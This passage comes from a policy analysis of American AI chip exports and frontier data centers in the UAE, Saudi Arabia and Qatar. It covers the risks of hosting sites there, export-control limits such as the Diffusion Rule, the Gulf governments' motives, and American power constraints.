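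The harm from losing a site would depend on the Gulf's share of the world's computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues believe that a country or bloc able to take even a single-digit share offline could do real damage, much as OPEC, the oil producers' group, can. CSIS sees less scope for an embargo because computing power depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, and no single country controls all of them. Washington has the strongest hold on chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argue in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* that threatening to withhold the next generation of chips is Washington's best tool for enforcing a deal, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years.

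A related danger is theft of model weights, whether by the host state or by others. In late 2024, the AI policy publication Transformer quoted researchers who expected companies to find it much harder to protect weights abroad, partly because American agencies would be less able to investigate and prevent theft there.

The democracies also already depend on autocratic money and energy. MGX has invested in the American Stargate project and is backing a French data center venture worth more than $30 billion. Amodei told his staff in 2025 that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment even though it would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder. Several likely coalition members have long bought Qatari gas. Opponents can reply that an investor has less power than a host state, because a shareholder can refuse to provide more money but cannot send police into a data center or copy weights from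 its machines. This reply addresses the worry about seizure better than the one about influence, since a company that expects to need more money has a reason to please potential investors.

### Chips that American developers do not get

Opponents also argue that the exports hurt American AI companies directly. "Every major AI company is racing to buy every chip it can find," wrote Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, so selling more chips to Gulf companies leaves fewer for American ones. They assume that Nvidia cannot expand production to meet the extra demand, that American companies could have bought and powered the exported chips, and that American developers will not use those chips in the Gulf.

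The last assumption does not hold for much of what Washington has approved, including Stargate UAE and probably the American-operated data centers in Qatar. The argument is stronger for the chips that Humain and QAI will keep for themselves or rent to customers outside the United States.

Whether American companies could power more chips at home is disputed, and the Carnegie researchers have shifted their position. In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called the need for foreign energy overblown. A year later, they and Teddy Tawil wrote that physical constraints, including power, prevent the United States from building the world's AI infrastructure alone.

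The argument about chips also conflicts with the plan for a coalition. A chip sold to a company in France or India is just as unavailable to an American developer as one sold to G42. This reason for opposing the Gulf deals therefore applies to exports to allies too, and supporters of a coalition have to accept that American companies will get fewer chips.

### The race to relocate

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn of "a race to the bottom" even if Washington approves sales only to American companies. Once one developer uses cheap Gulf energy and capital, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. The two writers assume that a company gains by moving, partly at its rivals' expense, that the harm from each move also falls on companies that stay at home, and that companies cannot make a binding promise to stay.

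The Carnegie paper's financial model estimates the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. A site in the United States is worth roughly $10 billion, and a year's delay reduces that value by about 5.5 percent. Before the war, a site in the UAE was worth about 3.5 percent more than one in the United States.

Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, each plan one such site, and all gains and losses are percentages of a site's value. A company gains 3.5 by building in the Gulf, a figure from the Carnegie model. If only one company moves, it also takes business worth 3 from its rival. Each move costs both companies 3, for instance because a model stolen in the Gulf creates a new competitor for both. These last two numbers are invented. The table shows each company's result relative to both building at home, with Alpha's first.

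| | Beta builds at home | Beta builds in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha builds at home** | 0, 0 | −6, 3.5 |
| **Alpha builds in the Gulf** | 3.5, −6 | −2.5, −2.5 |

If Beta stays, Alpha gets 3.5 by moving and 0 by staying. If Beta moves, Alpha loses 2.5 by moving and 6 by staying. Alpha therefore does better by moving, whatever Beta does, and the same is true for Beta. Both move and lose 2.5, though both would have preferred that neither moved.

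Each company moves if its gain plus the business it takes from the other (3.5 + 3) exceeds the harm it suffers from its own move. Both end up worse off if the gain is smaller than the harm from two moves. The companies therefore fall into the trap if each move harms each of them by between 1.75 and 6.5 percent. Below that range both are better off in the Gulf, and above it neither goes. More competitors make the trap easier to fall into, because every company bears the harm from every move. With eight, the number of American companies that BIS has approved in the UAE, the trap would begin at less than half a percent of harm per move.

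The war has probably weakened the incentive to move. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a six-month delay, higher building costs and war insurance would make an Emirati site worth 1.7 percent less than an American one, and that a long conflict would make it worth 7.8 percent less. If the other numbers stayed the same, neither company would move in either case. A site that opened later than an American one would also be less likely to win customers from a rival.

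In the example, a Gulf site replaces an American one. If a developer cannot get power at home, its alternative is no site at all, and the gain from building in the Gulf could approach the site's whole value. Both companies would then be better off for having gone, so the trap would not arise.

Much of the harm that opponents fear, such as stronger autocracies and American dependence on them, would also fall on the public rather than on the companies, so developers can profit in the Gulf anyway. This matters for policy because companies trapped by competition should welcome a rule that binds them all, whereas companies that profit while the public bears the harm will resist one. OpenAI has promoted Stargate UAE as a model for other countries, which fits the second case better.

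There is little evidence of a race. Transformer reported that by late 2024, Microsoft had a $1.5 billion investment deal with G42, Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to Saudi data centers, and Google had announced a partnership with the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The companies may have been following one another, or each may have wanted customers in the region.

A limit on the computing power any American company may place in one country, like the one in the Diffusion Rule, would stop a race directly. Faster construction at home would remove the gain that starts the race. In the Carnegie model, the United States overtakes the UAE if the typical American project takes nine months less. OpenAI got power to the first phase of its Abilene site in 13 months, nine fewer than the paper's pre-war estimate for a typical Emirati project.

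## The case for allowing it within limits

Even Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would accept some American data centers in the Gulf, so long as the largest and most advanced ones go elsewhere. Analysts in the middle position start from that concession and try to specify what should be allowed. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, assumes that some frontier computing will go abroad. It examines which workloads (computing jobs such as training a model or answering users' requests) can run in which countries, and on what conditions.

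Companies have a good reason to run inference near their users, because distance delays responses, while training can happen anywhere with enough chips and power. Brookings classes inference for a lab's own research as riskier, along with training, because both help develop the next model. The line between research and customer inference is hard to police because both are the same computation on the same chips, so an inspector would have to know who was running a job and why.

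Brookings also expects the answer to depend on the host's laws, on how closely its interests match Washington's, and on whether an American or a local company operates the site. It has not yet proposed any limits. The August paper begins a nine-month project with funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which is one of the eight American companies that BIS has approved in the UAE.

### The limits and their purposes

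*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the Gulf deals as prototypes that could carry American safeguards abroad if Washington set consistent terms. Pablo Chavez, who once led public policy at Google Cloud, would judge each project by the buyer's strategic alignment, the intended use, the host's ability to enforce safeguards and the size of the site. The terms would be set out in agreements between governments, standard American regulations and contracts between companies.

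Each limit under discussion guards against a different danger, so a deal can be strict about one danger and fail to address another. Capping the share of computing power that a company may hold abroad guards against dependence on the host government. If OpenAI had 5 percent of its chips in Abu Dhabi, losing them would be a setback, but if it had half of them there, the Emirati government could threaten its whole business.

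When an American company operates a site, the host country's company doesn't decide who uses the chips. The most developed case is Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42, under which Microsoft runs its cloud inside G42's buildings and G42 commits to screen out Chinese customers. A joint committee is supposed to check compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek penalties through arbitration in London instead of an Emirati court. Chavez found that the contract appears to cover only systems Microsoft operates, and that Stargate UAE had nothing equivalent in October 2025. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon is due to run the cloud in one project with Humain, while Humain will run its Nvidia-equipped sites itself.

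Keeping the most valuable weights at home is the surest protection against theft in the host country, but the developer must then offer Gulf customers an older model or serve them from data centers farther away. For sites that do hold weights, the alternative is to set security standards.

Matching investment addresses the complaint about offshoring, because the host pays for American data centers as well as its own. It does not reduce the host's leverage and may increase it. Chavez warns that Gulf money could pull American companies toward Emirati and Saudi priorities.

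Licenses and approvals that expire give the buyer a reason to keep its promises, since it must renew them to get more chips. However, the threat of non-renewal affects only future deliveries.

### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration put most of these limits into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) allowed some frontier computing abroad, and officials accepted that American developers might need large clusters there to stay ahead. The rule sorted countries into three groups, which law firms such as Perkins Coie labeled from Tier 1, the most trusted, to Tier 3, the most restricted.

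- **The United States and 18 partners:** Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Their companies could generally buy chips without a license after certifying that they would follow the rules.
- **Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China.** The existing restrictions stayed in place.
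- **Everyone else.** The Gulf states were here, and so were India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland.

BIS measured its limits for the third group in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000. A buyer could get the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. BIS required a license for larger orders and capped each country's licensed total at about 50,000 H100s through 2027, or twice that if its government gave security assurances.

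A local company could be exempted from the country total by becoming a "national validated end user", which required vetting and an agreement between the two governments. It then had its own ceiling in each country, rising from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these ceilings to keep such companies about a year, or one generation of models, behind the largest training clusters.

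Companies from the United States and its partners could apply for a single approval to build almost anywhere, as "universal validated end users". In return they had to accept limits on where their computing power went:

- An American company could put no more than 50 percent of it outside the United States.
- No company could put more than 25 percent outside the partner group.
- No company could put more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

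The shares applied only to companies with this approval, and only to chips that they or their corporate relatives owned.

The Bureau of Industry and Security attached further conditions to both kinds of approval. A validated company could not train the most advanced closed models, roughly those that took more than 10^26 FLOP, outside the partner countries without permission. It could fine-tune such a model there (train a finished model further) if that took no more than a quarter of the original computation. These limits did not apply to inference, including the research inference that worries Brookings. The conditions also left unclear whether reinforcement learning counted as training or fine-tuning, which matters more as developers spend more on it.

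The weights of such models could leave the partner countries only for secure sites that a partner-country company owned or operated. BIS required companies to limit how fast data could flow out through every connection to the weights. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a connection that leaked 130 kilobytes a second, about one small photograph, would release them all in six months. Any connection fast enough to do that had to run through a narrow, closely reviewed channel.

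Companies also had to report their chips twice a year, vet their staff and pass an annual outside assessment. These measures are suited to preventing theft and spying. BIS asked for procedures to prevent the seizure of chips as well, but no company could stop the host country's army from taking them.

### What a company with 10 GW could have built

An American company whose data centers used 10 GW in total, with the same chips everywhere, would have had to keep at least 5 GW in the United States. It could have put at most 2.5 GW outside the partner countries and at most 700 MW in any one non-partner country, so using the whole 2.5 GW would have taken at least four countries. To own a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, the company would have needed more than 14 GW worldwide.

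However, BIS measured shares by the chips' performance, so a site with newer chips would have reached the limit at a lower power. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the company would have the equivalent of about 12 million H100s if its existing sites resembled Abilene, and 7 percent of that is about 850,000. The chips that Epoch expects at Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi would match those 850,000 H100s using only about 425 MW.

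That is still nearly as much computing power as Abilene has now. A small share of a very large company's computing power can be enough for a frontier cluster, which explains why BIS also restricted training. The limit would have risen as the company grew, too. Eight companies of this size could together have placed 5.6 GW in the UAE, measured simply by power. That is more than the whole campus is planned to have, though only 7 percent of the companies' combined computing power.

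Epoch believes G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE. If so, they would have counted against G42's ceiling and not OpenAI's share. The project would probably have been limited by that ceiling, which for 2027 was less than a sixth of what Epoch expects the finished cluster to hold.

### What survives

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it promised to formally repeal and replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. More than a year later, in August 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* showed that the conditions for validated companies were still in the federal code. They have had little practical effect, since Chavez found no Gulf company that had received the status.

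The table compares them with the rule for the UAE that the Federal Register published in July 2026.

| Limit | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | UAE rule, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a company's computing power | 50, 25 and 7 percent | None |
| Number of chips | Ceilings for countries and local companies | None |
| Training the most advanced models | Only in partner countries, unless BIS agreed | No restriction |
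| Storing their weights | Partner countries, or secure sites that partner-country companies owned or ran | No restriction |
| Security and reporting | Detailed standards, yearly assessment, two chip reports a year | No set standard; BIS weighs the compliance record of new applicants |
| Approval of recipients | Validation by name for the largest buyers | Approval by name, except for Emirati government agencies |
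| Expiry | Usually one year to ship licensed chips | April 6, 2027, for G42 and Core42 only |
| Dangerous end uses and users | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The main remaining limit is approval by name, which controls who receives the chips but not what they do with them. In October 2025, Chavez expected licenses for the UAE to ban Chinese technology and staff and to require logs, audits and American inspections. G42 no longer needs a license, so BIS cannot attach those terms to one. The May 2025 agreement between the United States and the UAE may include them, but its details are not fully public.

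### Will the limits last, and will buyers accept them?

Opponents of the sites doubt that any limit will hold once companies have spent the money. Chavez, who favors the deals, describes how limits could fail through what he calls drift. An operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each step looks minor and complies with the rules, but the site ends up far larger than anything American officials assessed. By then, refusing an expansion is expensive. An empty hall at Stargate UAE, for example, would hurt OpenAI and Oracle as well as G42. Chavez wants officials to reassess a site's cumulative growth, but he finds that the agencies lack the staff to oversee deals on this scale.

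So far, BIS has loosened or dropped limits much earlier than this argument implies. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months, then replaced G42's fixed allotment of chips with an approval that has no published limit, while the first phase of Stargate UAE was still under construction. Sunk costs explain little of this. The officials who wanted the limits left office, and their successors had other priorities. Designing the limits better cannot solve this problem, although a limit in a statute would be harder to drop than one in a BIS rule. If BIS extends G42's approval at the April 2027 deadline and asks for nothing new, other expiry dates will be hard to take seriously.

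Supporters of the sites object that limits drive buyers to China. Chavez partly agrees, writing that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu do not wait for American decisions. He would require validation for large or risky projects but make it simpler. He also reports that allies resented the Diffusion Rule because nobody had clearly explained why they were outside the favored group. Poland, a NATO member, was in the same category as the UAE.

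Because Huawei's output is limited, the objection is stronger for a country that wants a few thousand chips than for Abu Dhabi. It is also stronger against limits on the buyer, such as customer checks and ceilings on chips, because a Chinese seller can offer to waive them. A cap on OpenAI's foreign share, or a ban on training its newest model in the Gulf, restricts OpenAI instead, and buying from Huawei would not bring OpenAI's training to Abu Dhabi.

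The middle position would therefore work best with limits on American companies, since these push fewer buyers toward China. BIS did nearly the opposite in July 2026, when it set an end date for G42's approval but placed almost no conditions on the eight American companies.

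## What the Gulf governments want

Gulf officials and the analysts who follow them describe five motives the governments have for building AI data centers: income after oil, a closer security tie to the United States, customers in Africa and Asia, good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and control over their own AI. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar pursue these aims differently, and the aims sometimes conflict. For example, the end date on G42's approval could force Emirati leaders to choose between buying as many American chips as they can and having a national AI company that Abu Dhabi controls.

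### Income after oil

The plans are older than ChatGPT. Qatar published a national vision in 2008 that aimed for a knowledge-based economy. In 2017, the UAE launched an AI strategy for 2031 and appointed the world's first minister for AI, an appointment some people mocked as premature. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, says the governments made these plans because oil and gas income is volatile and will run out. Before Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE's education minister, Sarah Al Amiri, said the country wanted to diversify into AI and technology, according to Egypt Independent.

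A data center that runs on Gulf gas gives the state another way to sell its gas, as computing instead of fuel, but the state still depends on gas. Selling computing is worthwhile if it earns more than exporting the gas would have, but officials have mostly announced capacity and cost, not expected profit. Alexander notes that power producers in the region have traditionally bought gas at well below market prices, so some of a data center's profit could be a state subsidy.

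The UAE left OPEC this year and can now invest the proceeds of higher output, including in the United States, according to Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge*. Abu Dhabi seems to be using oil revenue to buy other assets while oil still sells, rather than giving up oil.

The Gulf's reliance on migrant workers makes AI more attractive to its governments. Migrants' share of private-sector jobs ranges from 78 percent in Oman to 99 percent in Qatar. If AI replaces these workers, governments can make them leave, so most of the hardship would fall on foreigners. Citizens could lose jobs too, Alexander adds, because many do clerical work in government that AI could also do.

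### American protection and Chinese trade

Washington has openly rewarded military cooperation with chips. In the July 2026 rule, BIS cited decades of joint work against Iran and its allies, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters). This better explains why the UAE gets chips than why it wants them. The clearest Emirati statement came from Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, who said, "The UAE is all in on American tech, we are not hedging" (The National, 2026, *US-UAE investment surged in year since Trump visit, report says*).

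An ambassador would be expected to say that, so the UAE's past choices are more informative. Washington once required the UAE to remove Chinese equipment from its 5G mobile network as a condition for buying F-35 fighter jets. The UAE kept the equipment, which was cheaper than the alternatives and about as good. G42 did break with its Chinese suppliers in late 2023, largely because its leaders thought American companies were well ahead in AI.

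Alexander's two stories together suggest that Abu Dhabi sides with Washington when American technology is clearly better. If so, its loyalty could weaken as Huawei's chips improve.

Emirati money still goes to both the United States and China. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign wealth fund, invested in the Chinese AI developer MiniMax in January 2026. Fast Company Middle East described the 2025 chip deal as a success for a government balancing the two countries against each other. Al Otaiba's claim is therefore fairly accurate about AI chips, but not about investment or mobile networks.

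### Customers in Africa and Asia

According to the trade publication Semiconductor Digest, the Abu Dhabi campus is meant to serve the nearly half of the world's people who live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. Undersea cables through the region carry about a fifth of the world's data. Alexander argues that data centers there can answer requests from Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East with less delay than American ones.

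Nearby data centers can respond faster, but the advantage is small for many uses. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal takes at least 32 milliseconds to travel 3,200 kilometers and back, compared with at least 120 milliseconds from the American East Coast to Kenya and back. A person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the difference, though live translation or remote guidance of a vehicle could benefit.

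The Gulf companies also sell legal control. In January 2026, G42 launched what it calls digital embassies, which would let foreign governments keep data and run AI in its data centers under their own laws. Jesse Marks, who heads the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told the regional business news service EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. Customers would have to trust the UAE with their data, much as American developers must trust it with their models' weights.

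G42 has built NANDA, a language model for Hindi speakers, and announced a supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras. But its most ambitious African project, a 1 GW data center in Kenya planned with Microsoft in 2024, appears to be on hold.

### Models of their own

Control over AI means, at a minimum, having models that a foreign company can't switch off. All three states have produced some. In September 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights, and published the weights. The institute trained it in Amazon's cloud on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so Falcon 180B took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the 10^26 that the Diffusion Rule used to mark the most advanced models.

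Most of the other models were built for Arabic, which the large American developers had served poorly. G42, Abu Dhabi's AI university and Cerebras released Jais in August 2023. They trained it on a Cerebras supercomputer in California, using more English than Arabic text because there was too little Arabic text. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority made several versions of ALLaM by continuing to train Meta's Llama 2, and trained another from scratch. Qatar's Fanar, from a research institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, combines a small model trained from scratch with one based on Google's Gemma. The 2025 release of K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen.

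Much of this work is therefore only loosely "home-grown", but it still gives Gulf laboratories some independence. Neither Meta nor Alibaba can take back a model's weights once a laboratory has downloaded them, and the laboratory can adapt them as it likes. This independence covers only existing models, so a Gulf developer that wants to keep up needs either new open models from abroad or enough chips to train its own.

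Some in the region don't aim for full technological self-sufficiency. Eric Leandri, who heads the Abu Dhabi company Aleria, told The National that the Gulf doesn't need to recreate the whole technology ecosystem and could become a respected partner within it. Aleria sells governments AI that runs on their own infrastructure, using Nvidia chips.

### Three governments, three approaches

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
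|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI company | G42, founded 2018 | Humain, founded May 2025 | QAI, founded December 2025 |
| State investor | MGX, founded by G42 and Mubadala | Public Investment Fund | Qatar Investment Authority |
| Research | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI; Technology Innovation Institute | Saudi Data and AI Authority | Hamad Bin Khalifa University |
| Best-known models | Falcon, Jais, K2 Think | ALLaM | Fanar |
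| Defense status in Washington | Major Defense Partner | Major Non-NATO Ally | Major Non-NATO Ally |
| Access to American chips | License-free for approved recipients; G42's approval ends April 6, 2027 | License for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Up to 300,000 promised through 2028, a third of them for QAI |

The UAE started earliest and spreads its effort over several institutions. MGX aims for a $100 billion portfolio and has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The UAE also has the most secure access to chips. June Park, a political economist affiliated with Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Saudi Arabia's license "may be ephemeral" because BIS can revoke it for a particular product or user. She attributes the UAE's advantage partly to its closer defense relationship and partly to a BIS officer stationed there who works with Emirati authorities against smuggling.

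Saudi Arabia concentrates its effort in Humain, which took over ALLaM and merged with the AI arm of Aramco, the national oil company. The kingdom needs new income more than the UAE or Qatar do, because it has far less oil and fund wealth per citizen and many more citizens who need jobs. Microsoft aims to train three million Saudis in AI by 2030, about a third of the citizen workforce. Humain also relies more on partners' money, including a $5 billion partnership with Amazon.

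Qatar came last. Its sovereign wealth fund had invested heavily in foreign AI companies before it created QAI, which then announced a $20 billion venture with a fund run by the Canadian investor Brookfield. Soliman's report for the Middle East Institute proposes a joint Gulf stack and recommends building national capacity first and linking it later. Alexander found no sign of such a joint project. Separate national plans suit American suppliers because they can negotiate with three buyers who each want to be the region's hub.

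### Chips for investment

Besides paying for the chips, the UAE has offered to invest in the United States. In March 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, met Trump in the Oval Office. Afterward, a White House official announced that the UAE had committed to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework in the United States, according to TRT World's *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion investment framework in US*. In the AI agreement that followed in May, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025).

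Saudi Arabia made a similar offer, promising $600 billion that May and raising it to nearly $1 trillion in November 2025.

The Emirati pledge averages $140 billion a year. The US-UAE Business Council, which promotes trade between the two countries, counted more than $100 billion in "investments and deals" announced in the first year. Khaleej Times' *UAE ‘ahead of schedule’ to invest $1.4 trillion in US* (2026) reported that figure as money already invested, but the council had counted announcements. The pledge also covers procurement, so purchases of American goods may count toward it.

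In October 2026, Al Otaiba said the plan had beaten its first-year targets but did not give the targets or an itemized total, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026). Nobody outside the two governments can currently say how much the UAE has spent.

Some headline figures also include money from outside partners. The $25 billion energy and data center initiative that opened the framework was a partnership between the Abu Dhabi fund ADQ and an American firm, Energy Capital Partners. ADQ's share was up to $12.5 billion.

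The UAE would find it hard to meet its full $1.4 trillion pledge from new income alone. Before the war with Iran, the International Monetary Fund expected the country to run budget surpluses totaling $158 billion over five years, less than a quarter of the $700 billion that the pledge implies over that length of time. The rest would have to come from existing funds, their returns, borrowing or partners. More than a quarter of the pledge could go to energy instead of AI, since the UAE plans to raise its American energy investments from $70 billion to $440 billion by 2035.

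The matching commitment is more specific, and easier to meet than it sounds. The UAE and its partners say they have committed to 5.7 GW of new computing capacity in the United States, more than the whole Abu Dhabi campus. Little of the campus exists yet, so the UAE has little to match now. "Invest in" could also include buying existing capacity. MGX was part of the group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator with 5 GW of capacity, for $40 billion. If that counts, the UAE could match its entire campus without adding any capacity in the United States. Core42's American projects are much smaller, with 60 MW planned in New York and 20 MW leased in Minneapolis.

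In January 2025, an Abu Dhabi company with links to G42 bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democrats have questioned whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals and said before the midterm elections that they would investigate if they won Congress. Both governments deny any influence.

### Autonomy or dependence

Soliman thinks the Gulf will gain autonomy by building itself into America's computing network. He told EnterpriseAM that sovereignty is "a spectrum of growing autonomy that no single external power can fully gatekeep". If the Gulf became useful to American companies, they would have reasons to oppose cutting it off. He expects this "lock-in effect" to survive even a Democratic Congress. Open models, plentiful energy and careful investment would also give the Gulf room to act alone.

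The opposing view is that building more data centers could make the Gulf more dependent on the United States. Almost all of the Gulf's AI chips come from Nvidia, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle supply much of the software. More data centers built this way would mean more equipment that needs American replacements every few years. Soliman's argument is strongest for sites that American companies use, because those companies would lose their own capacity in a cutoff. It is weaker for chips that G42 runs for Emirati or African customers, because losing those chips would hurt few Americans.

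Neither side has published a forecast for April 6, 2027, when G42's approval runs out, but each view implies one. If Soliman is right, BIS would probably extend the approval without demanding much, because G42's American partners want it to continue. If his critics are right that the Gulf is dependent, Washington would probably demand concessions, perhaps a share in G42, American directors or more investment. Both views are consistent with an extension, so only its terms would help show which is right.

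The critics already have some evidence. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. A sale would hurt a business that sells independence, because American law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, said it would "fatally compromise the core pitch" of G42's sovereign data centers.

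Park expects Abu Dhabi to keep the approval without restructuring G42. Instead of becoming American, the company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, a case-by-case review. She thinks the ambiguity will last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk". This seems the most likely outcome, since G42 would keep its chips and Washington could still reconsider. G42 would also remain under Emirati control for as long as BIS allows.

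A lapse would hurt the UAE's goal of control more than its goal of income. Abu Dhabi could still earn money by supplying buildings and power to OpenAI and the other American companies, whose approvals have no end date. But the UAE would then be closer to a landlord than to the exporter of intelligence that Peng Xiao described.

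## Does a shortage of power force training out of the United States?

Whether Abu Dhabi becomes an exporter of intelligence or only a landlord, its plans depend on American developers wanting its electricity. In 2024 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gave a reason to think they would have little choice. Its argument had four steps:

1. The computation behind the most advanced models was growing about fivefold a year, so by 2030 the largest clusters would need around 5 GW.
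2. Counting the data centers that run finished models as well, AI's power demand worldwide could grow by more than 130 GW by 2030, from about 10 GW.
3. American power generation would grow by only about 30 GW, mostly from wind and solar farms that cannot supply a data center around the clock.
4. Most new AI data centers would therefore have to go abroad, and most training might have to go with them.

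The 130 GW figure was uncertain from the start. The institute used five methods, which put the growth in power demand from AI data centers worldwide at 60 to 330 percent of the expected growth in American power supply. If the expected American growth was 30 GW, that range is 18 to 99 GW, and 130 GW fits only if the expected growth was larger. At the low end, the United States could have powered all the world's new AI data centers if no other industry had wanted the electricity.

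The argument also compared the whole world's demand with one country's supply. The United States may not be able to host everything, but the largest training runs need only a small part of the total. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that American utilities support, have forecast that the largest single runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. Even 16 GW would fit within 30 GW of new generation, though other industries would be competing for it. With government help, the United States could probably build more 5 GW data centers by 2030 than the one planned in Abu Dhabi. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer in late 2024 that the country could probably build only a few by then, even with that help.

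The forecast of demand has held up well. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, roughly three times Epoch's estimate a year earlier. The forecast of supply looks less accurate, because developers stopped waiting for grid power.

### From an empty site to a working one

A developer who wants grid power first asks the grid operator for a connection. The operator's engineers simulate the network at its busiest hour to find which lines and substations would overload. The developer sees the bill for the upgrades and decides whether to go on. If it does, it gets a second study and a second bill, for the physical connection. The utility starts building once the developer signs an agreement. The median time from request to agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data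 centers can't plug in* (2026). Power plants wait in a similar queue, and their median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

Much of the delay comes from projects that nobody will build. Joining the queue costs almost nothing and operators take requests in order, so developers file speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force engineers to redo the studies for projects later in the queue. In October 2025, developers were asking to connect 143.5 GW of data centers to the main Texas grid, where record demand was 85.9 GW.

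The upgrades then need equipment such as large transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the site. Transformers once took 24 to 30 months to arrive and now take four or five years, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute. The Ohio utility AEP has stopped connecting new data centers. New transmission lines take about ten years on average, largely because every jurisdiction and landowner along the route has to agree.

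A developer can skip most of this by building a power plant on its own land. This is called "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the grid operator's meter. The plant still needs an air permit, and federal rules base the requirements on how much it would emit if it ran at full capacity all year. For most gas plants, more than 250 tons of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides triggers a full review with modeling and public comment, which can add years. Below that threshold, a state or county can issue a simpler permit, and developers sometimes qualify by promising to burn less fuel or run the plant for fewer hours.

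Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters*, describe the effort developers will make to find a friendly regulator. Elon Musk's xAI put its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and the power plant on the other side. Mississippi let the turbines run without an air permit for up to 12 months as "temporary" units, an exemption that opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

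### What developers have built

Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center in the world, at about 946 MW in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch projects that OpenAI's American Stargate sites will together exceed 9 GW by 2029, compared with the 1 GW the company plans in Abu Dhabi.

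On-site gas accounts for a growing part of this. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for equipment to power AI data centers on site, with about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter of 2026 alone. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells this data and was an early advocate of on-site gas, so they have some stake in its growth. They expect only about 3 GW of American computing load to run on such power by the end of 2026.

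Orders for generating equipment overstate how much computing it will power. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, which was about to open in September, has more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, a total of over 2.1 GW for 1.4 GW of computers. The surplus presumably covers cooling, repairs and breakdowns. If other developers build in the same proportion, 75 GW of equipment would run about 50 GW of computers. That is still well above the 30 GW by which the Institute for Progress expected the whole American power supply to grow, although some of the equipment may go to other countries and some projects will fail. Oracle's 1.3 GW Project Jupiter in New Mexico had to switch to less polluting fuel cells after trouble with permits, and its gas pipeline is late.

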